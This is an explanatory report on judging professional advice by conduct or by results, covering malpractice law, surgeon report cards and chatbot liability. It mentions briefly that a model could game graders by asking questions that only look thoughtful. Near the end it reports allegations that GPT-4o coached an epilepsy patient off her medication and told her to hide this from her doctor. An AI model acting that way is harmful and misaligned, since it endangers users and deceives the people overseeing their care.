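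Forethought wrote ideal replies to several invented requests and compared them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots often gave a detailed analysis straight away when they should have asked questions first. When a product manager wanted ideas for a new career, for instance, Forethought wanted more emphasis on why he was restless. The exercise was exploratory and took a couple of days, and the only evidence that the ideal replies are better is the writer's own judgment.

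Rules like these have advantages over rewards for results. A grader can check whether the chatbot asked about the pain in the man's jaw without seeing his medical records or waiting to learn whether he survived. A chatbot that gave sound advice doesn't lose marks because the patient was unlucky. A rule against frightening people into compliance applies even when fear would have worked.

But a grader still has to decide whether a reply follows the rules, so the method has many of HealthBench's weaknesses. A model could learn to ask questions that look thoughtful in a transcript but don't affect its advice. The rules also depend on guesses about what helps. For example, one of Forethought's tests for whether to challenge how a user sees a decision is whether the user would be grateful, now or in hindsight, but a chatbot can't observe how the user feels later.

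It seems best to train on rules and use real results to test whether the rules work. For example, a developer could randomly give half of its users a version that asks two questions before answering anyone with chest pain, then compare how many people in each group have a heart attack that goes untreated. The questions might reveal more emergencies, but they might also lead some people to close the app before reaching the advice to call an ambulance. A grader who reads only completed conversations would miss those cases.

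## How professionals are judged on their conduct

Courts and regulators mostly judge doctors, lawyers and financial advisers on whether they acted competently and put the client's interests first. A bad result alone does not prove misconduct, because patients can die, cases can fail and investments can lose money even when the adviser is competent.

### What a client has to prove

A client who sues an adviser for *negligence* has to prove four things. First, the adviser owed the client a *duty* of care, which normally begins when the adviser takes the client on. Second, the adviser *breached* that duty by falling below the *standard of care*, the level of conduct the law requires of a reasonably competent professional. Third, the breach *caused* harm, meaning the client would probably have avoided the harm if the breach had not happened. Fourth, the harm was a *loss* that a court can value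 in money, such as an injury or wasted savings.

In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a family failed to prove a breach of duty. Neil McCulloch, who was 39, was admitted to hospital twice with chest pain. On 3 April 2012 he told a cardiologist that he had no pain, and she did not suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. He went home three days later and died the next day from a build-up of fluid around his heart. His family argued that the cardiologist should have offered the drug, that he would have taken it, and that it would have saved him.

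The family lost on the first of those points. One expert said it was usual to prescribe the drug even to a patient without pain, because it would reduce the fluid. Another saw no benefit in the drug for a patient without pain, and thought McCulloch's stomach trouble was a reason to avoid it. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable and so ruled that the cardiologist had not been negligent, even though her patient died four days later.

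A client can also prove a clear breach and still lose because they can't prove that it caused the harm. Suppose a doctor carelessly sent home all 50 people with heart attacks in the earlier chest-pain example, so that 20 of them died instead of 5. If a court had only these figures to go on, each of the 20 families could show a 75% chance that hospital treatment would have saved their relative. All 20 would win full compensation because that chance is more than half. If treatment would have saved only 8 of the 20, each family could show only a 40% chance, and none would win, although the doctor had caused eight deaths.

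Some US courts avoid this result by awarding part of the damages for a lost chance of survival. The medical malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a section on such claims. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements are influential summaries of US law.

### The standard of care in medicine

British judges use the test from *Bolam* (1957) to decide whether a doctor was negligent in diagnosis or treatment. A doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree with it. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that in rare cases a judge may reject such an opinion if it cannot withstand logical analysis.

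*Bolitho* also shows that a claim can fail even when a doctor was negligent. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup and had trouble breathing. A nurse called for a doctor, who didn't come, and Patrick suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. According to the Law Gazette, both sides agreed that failing to come was negligent and that putting a tube in his airway would have prevented the damage. But the defence argued that the doctor wouldn't have used a tube even if she had come, and a respected expert supported that choice. The claim failed at trial, in the Court of Appeal and in the House of Lords, according to Timms' *Clinical Negligence*.

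Judges apply a different test to what doctors tell patients. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, because serious injury to the baby was unlikely and she thought most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left with cerebral palsy.

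In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the patient and held that medical custom does not determine how much a patient should know. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. The doctor must also explain the risks and alternatives in terms the patient can understand, and a signature on a consent form isn't enough.

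This test is close to a test of whether the patient could make a good decision by her own values. *McCulloch* limits it by requiring doctors to discuss only the alternatives they consider reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion agrees with them.

*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) argues that the long-standing textbook rule, that American doctors set their own legal standard by custom, was out of date. In most other trades, a defendant can't escape liability by showing that everyone else was equally careless. By 2000, about 40% of states had adopted the language of reasonable care for doctors, and standard jury instructions in a majority of states now use similar wording.

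The American Law Institute's new restatement, approved in 2024, defines reasonable care in section 5 as what similar medical providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Suppose 70% of doctors skip a follow-up test, but most of them admit that a competent doctor would order it. A jury could find a doctor who skipped the test negligent under section 5, whereas the old rule would have protected her because she followed custom.

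Peters strongly supports the change, but he advised the restatement's drafters. The restatement isn't binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The US Supreme Court cited the restatement in March 2026, according to The ALI Adviser, but in a free-speech case about counsellors who offer conversion therapy to minors.

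### Why a client has to win the original case

Lawyers, too, have to show the skill that is normal in their profession, and a reasonable tactical choice isn't negligent just because it failed. Some breaches, such as a missed deadline, are easy to prove. Proving that the breach caused harm is usually harder, because the client has to show that she would have won the original case. Lawyers call this the *case within a case*.

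If the Los Angeles tenant whose defence had a 30% chance of success had a lawyer who forgot to file her response, she would lose by default. To recover damages from the lawyer in most US states, she would have to persuade a second court that she would probably have beaten her landlord. She couldn't do that with a 30% chance, so the lawyer would owe her nothing. Without this rule, which seems harsh, a lawyer who missed the deadline in a hopeless case would have to pay the client for something she was never going to get.

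Years may have passed since that winter by the time the second court hears the evidence about the broken heating. The lawyer, who was going to argue that the client's defence was strong, now has an incentive to argue that it was weak. If the original claim was for money, the client may also have to show that the other side could have paid. If the case would probably have settled, the court has to guess what the two sides would have agreed, rather than how a trial would have ended.

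English courts are more generous to a client who has lost a real chance of winning, because they put a value on the chance itself. Winning would have left the tenant $4,000 better off than losing, and she would have kept her home. A 30% chance of winning is therefore worth $1,200, plus something for the home. This seems fairer, since her lawyer did deprive her of something valuable, but a judge has to estimate the odds of winning a trial that never took place. English courts don't do the same for patients who lose a less-than-even chance of recovery.

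### Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

The standards for American financial advisers depend on how they are registered and whom they advise, but under all of them a recommendation is judged on what the adviser knew, or should have found out, when making it.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Brokers advising institutions and others outside the rule below | Reasonable grounds to think the investment suits the client's finances, goals and tolerance for risk |
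| Regulation Best Interest | Brokers advising ordinary investors, since 2020 | Acting in the client's best interest at the time, weighing costs and alternatives, and disclosing and limiting conflicts |
| Fiduciary duty | Registered investment advisers | Care and loyalty throughout the relationship, with conflicts either removed or disclosed fully enough for the client to consent |

Suppose a 35-year-old woman has $100,000 to invest for retirement, and two nearly identical stock funds charge 0.1% and 1% a year. The more expensive fund costs her an extra $900 in the first year and pays her broker a commission. Both funds suit her, so under the suitability standard alone the broker could probably recommend the more expensive one. Under Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), he would need a better reason than his commission. He doesn't always have to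 recommend the cheapest fund. His duty mostly ends with the recommendation unless he agreed to monitor her account. An investment adviser's fiduciary duty continues, so an adviser might have to tell her if a cheaper version of her fund became available later.

Whether an adviser broke the rules has little to do with whether the investment made money. An adviser who recommended the riskier portfolio to the 64-year-old woman with the mortgage would have breached any of these standards that day, even if the portfolio then gained 30% and left her with no loss to sue over. If the 35-year-old's cheap fund fell by 20%, she would have lost money, but her adviser would not have breached the standards.

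### What works without a lawsuit

Other rules apply even when nobody sues. Doctors and lawyers have to pass exams and obtain a licence before they practise, and most financial advisers have to qualify and register. These requirements keep out some incompetent people, but the exams test competence only at the time they are taken. Disciplinary bodies can act later, and they don't need proof that the conduct caused harm. For example, a medical board can suspend a surgeon who operates while drunk even if every patient recovers.

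Conflict-of-interest rules prevent some bad advice. A lawyer can't represent both the landlord and the tenant in an eviction case, even if she intends to be fair. US law also generally bars doctors from sending patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, to laboratories they own. Peters cites studies in which doctors who owned a laboratory or X-ray facility ordered its tests far more often than other doctors. Banning these referrals avoids the need to prove that any one test was unnecessary, which would be very hard.

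Professionals also have to keep records. Investment advisers registered with the SEC, for example, generally have to keep their written recommendations for at least five years. Without such records, an investigator would struggle to find out what an adviser knew at the time. But advisers write these records themselves, and the trial in Nigeria suggested that better notes don't always mean better care.

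Compulsory insurance ensures that clients who win a claim can collect the money. Solicitors in England must carry it, and doctors throughout the UK need insurance or an equivalent, but most US states let lawyers practise without any.

An ombudsman is a cheaper alternative to a court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service investigates complaints free of charge and decides what would be fair and reasonable. If the customer accepts the decision, the firm must comply. This makes it worthwhile to complain about losses too small to justify a lawsuit, but the customer still has to suspect that something went wrong.

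### How much harm malpractice claims find

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Its researchers reviewed the records of a random sample of patients who had been in New York hospitals in 1984, and checked statewide data for malpractice claims by those patients. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) report that medical negligence had injured 280 of the patients, 8 of whom made a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 3.2%, so the exact figure is uncertain but clearly small.

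The researchers estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries in the state that year and 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries (about 13%). This simpler comparison makes the system look better than it was, because in most of the sampled claims, the reviewers did not think negligence had injured the patient. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* notes that the reviewers found no evidence of any medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims. The company insures doctors, so it has a reason to stress that figure.

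A doctor's clean record also proves little. About 1% of the patients suffered a negligent injury. More than 98% of them made no claim, compared with more than 99.8% of the other patients. Learning that a patient made no claim therefore lowers the chance that the patient suffered a negligent injury only from 1% to about 0.99%.

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examines what happens to people who do claim. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged whether a medical error had caused an injury. They found no injury in 3% of the claims. The table shows the 1,404 claims in which they found an injury and could judge its cause.

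| | Insurer or court paid | No payment |
|---|---|---|
| Error caused the injury | 653 | 236 |
| No error | 145 | 370 |

Of these claims, 37% involved no error, and most of those went unpaid. When claims without an error were paid, the average payment was $313,205, compared with $521,560 for claims with one. A payment is fairly good evidence that someone made an error, since 82% of the paid claims involved one. Nonpayment is much weaker evidence that nobody made an error, because 39% of the unpaid claims involved one.

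The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgment. They also found some errors much harder to judge than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, pairs of reviewers scored 0.80 on surgery but only 0.42 on missed or delayed diagnosis. A missed diagnosis is much more like bad advice than a surgical slip is. In another part of the Harvard study, Leape (1991) reports that negligence accounted for 75% of injuries from diagnostic mishaps and 17% of those from surgery. The mistakes most relevant to advice therefore seem to be the most likely to involve negligence and the hardest for experts to agree about.

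Together, the two studies suggest that about 15 out of 1,000 negligent injuries would lead to a claim. If 73% of those claims succeeded, as in the later study, about 11 patients would receive money. The studies cover different years and places, and an error isn't quite the same as negligence, but better data would have to be very different to change the conclusion that few negligently injured patients are compensated. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution. For every dollar of compensation, lawyers, experts and courts cost another 54 cents.

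More recent figures mostly count claims and leave out injuries that never led to one. Litigation and Trial (2011), a lawyer's blog, quotes a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found 5% to 22% of doctors faced a claim each year, depending on their specialty, and only 1% to 5% had a claim that led to a payment. Studdert and colleagues also cite a later study in Utah and Colorado as evidence that the great majority of patients injured by negligence do not sue. There seems to be no comparable study of lawyers' clients or of investors, who may find bad advice even harder to recognise.

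### Whether conduct is the right test

Judging conduct is fairer to advisers than judging results. A cardiologist can control which questions she asks, but not whether a patient's heart stops four days later. If she were liable for every death, she would have good reason to turn away the sickest patients. An expert can also judge conduct in a single case. He can read one man's notes and see that nobody asked about jaw pain, whereas showing that advice saves lives takes data from thousands of patients.

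In practice, luck still matters a great deal. If a doctor carelessly sends home 50 people with heart attacks and 30 survive, most of the survivors will have little to sue over, although she treated all 50 equally badly. Experts who know that a patient died may also struggle to ignore this when judging whether his doctor was careless.

A more serious objection is that a whole profession can be wrong. Peters describes how cancer surgeons were so sure of the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation, that they delayed trials of it for decades. It proved worthless. Under a custom-based standard, surgeons who refused to perform it took a legal risk, while those who performed it were safe. Practice can also lag behind evidence that nobody disputes. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood sugar reduced the complications of diabetes, only a quarter of diabetic patients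 were getting the recommended number of tests each year.

The new restatement helps the diabetic patients, because most doctors would agree that a competent colleague orders the tests. It would have helped the women who had mastectomies much less, because surgeons sincerely regarded the operation as competent care. Experts can tell whether an adviser followed what their profession considers good practice, but trials or other evidence about results are needed to find out whether the practice is good.

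The failure to find harm is easier to fix, because regulators can review a sample of ordinary files, as the Harvard researchers did, instead of waiting for complaints. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority did this after thousands of steelworkers gave up guaranteed company pensions in 2017, and judged nearly half of the advice they had received unsuitable. In 2023 it began requiring the firms to review their old cases and pay compensation where they owed it, even if the client hadn't complained. The firms owed nothing to some of the people they had advised badly, because rising interest rates had made the lost pensions cheaper to replace.

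## What happens when advisers are judged on results

Trials can show that a treatment works, but not which doctors use it well. To find that out, some governments have tracked the results of individual professionals. They have done this most thoroughly for heart surgeons, because operations are easy to count and death is a clear outcome. Heart surgeons also advise patients, and must tell some of them that an operation isn't worth the risk. Publishing death rates affected that advice.

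### Observed and expected deaths

Surgeons who operate on sicker patients have higher death rates. *Risk adjustment* accounts for this by comparing the actual number of deaths with the number a statistical model predicts for the same patients. The model uses records of earlier operations to estimate each patient's risk of death from facts such as age and kidney function, then adds up those risks to get the expected number of deaths.

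For example, if a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 6% risk, the expected number is 0.8 + 1.2, or 2 deaths. If 3 die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5. A colleague whose 100 patients all have a 6% risk, and who loses 5 of them, has a ratio of 0.83. More of her patients died, but she did better than expected and he did worse. To make the ratio easier to read, an analyst can turn it back into a death rate:

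risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average rate for all surgeons

With an average of 2%, his adjusted rate is 3% and hers is about 1.7%.

The risk-adjustment model can only use information that someone recorded. A surgeon can see that a patient is frail or confused, but if the database has no column for that, operating on him makes the surgeon's results look worse than they should. Recorded illness can also increase without patients becoming sicker. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the proportion of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled in the two years after the state began collecting the data. Some of the increase was probably due to overdue improvements in record-keeping. But recording more illness raises the number of expected deaths, so a surgeon's ratio of actual to expected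 deaths can fall even if no more patients survive.

### How much of a surgeon's record is luck

Even with perfect risk adjustment, chance still affects results. If a surgeon performs n operations and each patient has a probability p of dying, the number of deaths typically varies by √(np(1−p)). With 100 operations and a 2% risk, that is √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.4 deaths around an expected 2. An average surgeon has about a 13% chance of losing no patients and a 14% chance of losing four or more, at least double the average rate.

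Suppose a regulator investigates every surgeon who has five or more deaths in 100 such operations. It would investigate about 5% of average surgeons and only 37% of surgeons whose true death rate is twice the normal rate. If 50 surgeons in 1,000 were that bad, the regulator would investigate about 19 of them and 48 average ones. To identify about 85% of the bad surgeons with a similar rate of false alarms, it would have to wait until each surgeon had done 500 operations.

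A clean record is therefore weak evidence of a surgeon's skill if the surgeon has done few operations. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* covers 614 heart surgeons in five US states. The surgeons' adjusted patient death rates after bypass surgery averaged 1.68% and ranged from zero to almost 17%, though much of that spread is probably due to chance. Patients' online ratings of the surgeons averaged 4.4 out of 5 and had no detectable relationship with the death rates. Chance variation in the death rates would hide a weak relationship, but the ratings clearly weren't a substitute for the death rates.

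### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Since the totals are so noisy, a hospital might instead ask experts to review each death and decide whether operating was a mistake. But the experts would know that the patient had died, and people find that hard to ignore.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions along with everything the decision-maker had known. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died. The students judged the decision more favourably when he lived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Across five experiments, a good result also made the decision-maker seem more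 competent. Students who were asked whether results should affect their judgment said no, but the results still influenced them.

A bad result can be real evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by giving the students in their study all the information the decision-maker had. Anaesthetists showed the same bias when they reviewed cases for *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). They were much less likely to call identical care appropriate if the injury was permanent instead of temporary. One remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers until they have judged the decision.

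### Report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records of elderly Americans treated between 1987 and 1994 to compare changes in those two states with changes elsewhere. It covered everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as bypass patients, because surgeons can turn down a bypass patient but have little influence over who has a heart attack.

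Bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients. Hospital spending on these patients in the year before surgery fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, with no such fall among heart attack patients. The table shows outcomes for heart attack patients within a year, in percentage points. "Sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before the attack.

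| Effect of report cards | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Had an artery widened with a balloon | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Back in hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Back in hospital with another heart attack | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The extra operations went to healthier people, who gained little from them. Sicker patients did worse, and the rise in heart failure is large compared with the average rate of about 9% among all heart attack patients. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points or showed no clear change, depending on when the researchers assumed the New York report cards took effect.

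Deaths among people who had a bypass fell by about one percentage point under report cards. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to surgeons choosing healthier patients, so the figures for this group alone would have made report cards seem to save lives. An earlier survey that they cite supports this explanation, with 63% of heart surgeons saying that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

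The evidence of harm isn't conclusive, because only two states had these report cards and something else that changed there at the same time could have affected the results. The loss of balloon treatment also can't explain all of the harm. Even if every patient who missed it had developed heart failure as a result, that would account for only 1.5 of the 2.1 extra cases per 100 patients. Dranove and colleagues point to longer delays before treatment and to other changes they couldn't observe. They also found a benefit, as the sickest heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, where they probably had more to gain.

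### Evidence that report cards improved care

The best-known result in favour of report cards is also from New York. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hannan and colleagues found a fall in the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Good, middling and poor performers all improved. But these rates cover only people who had the operation, and they rely on the same records in which lung disease had suddenly become common.

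Later evidence partly answers that objection. Dranove and colleagues had at most four years of data after publication began, and they said the long-run effects might be better, as weak surgeons stopped operating and others improved. Healthcare Economist's *Does putting health care report cards online matter* (2014) describes a study by Chou and colleagues of what happened after Pennsylvania put its report cards online in 1998. Hospitals that faced more competition spent more on each patient and had fewer deaths among the severely ill, the group that seemed to suffer in the first years.

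Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that public reporting has brought modest improvements overall, though their narrative review did not formally assess study quality. Other reviews have been less favourable. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* cites a randomised trial in which publishing hospitals' quality indicators did not significantly improve the care of patients with heart attacks or heart failure.

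On balance, report cards probably made surgery safer for the people who got it but harmed some people who didn't, at least at first. The amount of harm depends on which patients the state counts. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, so that a hospital can't improve its figures by refusing to operate. States can also leave the most desperate cases out of the published death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues report that after some states did this for patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood after a heart attack, surgeons and hospitals became less reluctant to treat them.

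### Paying for what can be measured

Publishing results affects a professional's reputation, and paying for them affects her income as well. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed why this can make the work worse even when the measure is accurate. Suppose an adviser spends m hours on work her employer can measure, such as signing clients up for pensions, and u hours on work it can't, such as finding out whether they need the money sooner. Her pay is a salary s plus a bonus b for each measured hour, and her effort has a cost C that depends only on her total hours:

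what she gains = s + b × m − C(m + u)

Moving an hour from u to m earns her b without adding to her work. So if b is at all above zero, she should spend all her time on measured work. If b is zero, she gains nothing by favouring either kind and can divide her time as her employer asks. When clients need both kinds of work, a plain salary is then better than any bonus.

Advisers usually care about their clients, which limits how much effort they shift from unmeasured work to measured work. In 2004 the UK began paying family doctors for meeting targets, such as controlling patients' blood pressure. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran et al., 2011) found that care covered by the targets improved faster at first, while other care eventually fell slightly below its earlier trend. The scheme may still have been worthwhile, since the losses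 were small.

Many American lawyers who represent injured people work for a *contingency fee*, often a third of whatever the client recovers and nothing if she loses. Suppose the other side offers $90,000 early on, and 200 more hours of work would raise that to $120,000. The client would gain another $20,000 and the lawyer $10,000, or $50 an hour, so he has a reason to recommend the first offer. A lawyer who charged $200 an hour would have the opposite incentive, because the extra work would earn him $40,000 but add only $30,000 to the settlement.

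Contingency fees also make lawyers selective about the cases they take. People with hopeless claims benefit because they get an honest opinion from someone with money at stake. But this doesn't help the Los Angeles tenant with the broken heating, because letting her keep her home wouldn't produce any money for a lawyer to share.

### The Consumer Duty

Regulators can look at results without ranking or paying anyone. Since July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required British financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Products should meet the needs of the people they are sold to, prices should be fair for what customers get, customers should be able to understand what firms tell them, and support should help customers use what they bought. Firms must monitor all four outcomes, check whether some groups of customers fare worse than others,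 and report to their boards every year.

The Duty is still largely a test of conduct, because the regulator asks what a prudent firm would reasonably have done, and none of the four outcomes guarantees how much money a customer ends up with. But firms now have to look for evidence that their conduct works.

Results from many customers can reveal problems that no single customer's file would. The British regulator found that only about 6% of what customers paid in premiums for GAP insurance, which tops up the payout when a car is written off, came back to them in claims. A customer who never claimed might just not have had her car written off, so her file alone would not have revealed the problem. In early 2024, after the regulator's finding, companies with about 80% of the market agreed to pause sales.

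Advice is harder to monitor in this way. In 2024 the regulator reviewed how large insurers monitored outcomes and found that many concentrated on whether staff had completed a process. Its own figures can have the same weakness. In February 2025 it reported that 22 of the largest advice firms had delivered about 83% of the regular reviews their clients were due, and that in most other cases the client had declined or not replied. These figures are useful for catching firms that charge for reviews they don't carry out, but a client can have a review every year and still be in the wrong pension.

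### Utah's legal sandbox

In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court created a *sandbox*, a supervised pilot that lets companies owned by non-lawyers, and people who aren't lawyers, offer legal services that the usual rules forbid. Companies report how many services they provide, and the state's Office of Legal Services Innovation collects complaints. The office looks for three kinds of harm to clients: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use a legal right, and buying a service they didn't need.

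*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) has the latest results. By January 2024, companies had provided 76,216 services and clients had made 14 complaints, nine of them about one of the three harms. That is one complaint for every 5,444 services (the evaluation gives 4,011, which doesn't match its own totals) and one harm complaint for every 8,468. Three audits found no substantial harm.

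These numbers are reassuring only if clients who are harmed notice it and complain. In the New York hospital study, about 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. If clients in Utah complained about harm equally rarely, nine complaints would represent almost 600 harmed clients, or one in every 130 services. The true number is probably lower, because complaining is much easier than suing, but we can't tell from the counts how much lower. Cornett and colleagues acknowledge that data on quality are extremely limited, and that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on ordinary lawyers, so we can't tell whether the sandbox is safer than a law firm.

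The sandbox also provides less evidence about AI than its purpose suggests, because lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement provided 79% of the services. LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) reports that AI-powered services have been modest. The pilot ends in 2027. A better final evaluation would check how cases ended for a random sample of clients, including those who never complained.

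### What carries over to AI

One great advantage of measuring an AI model rather than a surgeon is that the same model advises millions of people. The table compares the surgeon with a chatbot that a million people consult about problems that kill 2% of them.

| | Surgeon | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 2 | 20,000 |
| Typical variation through chance | 1.4 (70%) | 140 (0.7%) |
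| Extra deaths if people are 10% sicker than the records show | 0.2 | 2,000 |

Chance has almost no effect on the overall results of a chatbot with a million users. Its developer could also check results for small groups, since a condition that affects one user in 1,000 would still provide 1,000 cases, more than many surgeons see in years.

The last row shows an error that a large sample can't fix. If the chatbot's users are 10% sicker than the records show, a good chatbot will have 2,000 more deaths than expected, about 14 times the typical variation. An analyst who didn't account for the hidden illness would be almost certain that the chatbot was dangerous. The same error would be too small to notice in the surgeon's results.

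Errors of this kind are likely with chatbots because users decide for themselves whether to consult one, and the only information about them may be what they typed, whereas a surgeon's patients have at least had tests. This makes it very hard to compare chatbots with human advisers on raw results, but it matters much less when a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot.

Frequent new versions make it hard to judge pension advice on its results, but they are less of a problem when results appear within weeks. If a million people used a version over three months, about 500 would use it every hour, and 500 cases were enough to identify most of the surgeons with twice the normal death rate. The developer would then have to wait 30 days to learn who had died, and could still act while the version was in use. A model that gave pension advice would be replaced long before anyone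 knew how the savers had fared, whereas a surgeon's record over the past five years describes someone who is still operating.

The lack of a case file matters most, because without one there are no results to adjust or compare. New York could publish death rates because hospitals recorded every operation, the patient's condition beforehand and whether the patient survived. A chatbot's developer may have a transcript, but it seldom shows who the patient was, when the case ended or how it turned out. If a woman asks about her chest pain three times in a week, once from her husband's account, the developer can't easily tell that all three conversations are about the same case.

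Hospitals could avoid some of this by starting from the illness, as Dranove and colleagues recommend. They could ask everyone admitted with a heart attack whether they had consulted an AI system first, what it advised, and how long they waited before coming in. The hospital already has the diagnosis and the result, and no company could improve its figures by discouraging difficult users. People who followed bad advice and died at home would still be missing from the data, unless whoever certified the death asked the family the same questions.

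## Who answers for AI advice

No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer must compensate a user for bad medical, legal or financial advice from its chatbot. Several lawsuits filed in 2026 raise the question. Developers tell users not to rely on the advice, and US states have mostly restricted what a chatbot may claim to be.

### What OpenAI promises

In October 2025 OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT kept answering such questions, though some readers of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) thought the rule meant it would stop. Kanchwala (2025), in *No change in our terms*, reports that Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, said the rule wasn't new and the model behaved as before. Earlier versions of the policy had a similar rule for companies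 that built products on OpenAI's models, and the revision applied one set of rules to everyone. The policy doesn't mention court documents, although The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) reports that OpenAI also prohibited drafting them.

The revision affected who could be blamed more than it affected behaviour. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, interprets it as an attempt to limit liability. Under the 2025 wording, a woman who got advice from ChatGPT on how to take her medicine was arguably breaking OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, narrowed the ban to building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others, so someone asking about her own illness no longer seems to break it.

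US users also accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), agreeing to rely on answers at their "sole risk" and not as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users must take most disputes to a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days.

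One argument for terms like these is that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot isn't their lawyer or doctor, as the lawyer Brenda Leong says in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. But the limits apply only as far as the law allows. California law governs the terms, and in *Tunkl* (1963) the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before treating him. Although a chatbot isn't a hospital, a California court might also refuse to enforce a $100 limit on liability for a fatal medical error.

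The terms are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's products. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) invites people to connect their medical records and ask about their test results, but adds that the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That phrase has a legal purpose, because US regulators decide whether software is a medical device partly by its maker's intended use. A man who uploads his blood results and asks what is wrong with him probably won't notice the distinction. The terms also forbid using an answer about a person to make medical decisions about them. OpenAI presumably means decisions about other people, but read literally, the rule would stop him from using the answer to decide whether to see a doctor.

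### Negligence and the death of Bowen Wan

A user who sues a developer for negligence has to prove the same four things as a patient suing a doctor: duty, breach, causation and loss. A doctor takes on a duty of care by accepting a patient, but a developer such as OpenAI can argue that it never accepted one. If a court finds a duty, it has to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done, without the standards of a long-established profession to guide it. The user then has to prove that she followed the advice and that it harmed her.

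Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. They also allege that it told her not to mention the plan to her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. No court has tested these allegations.

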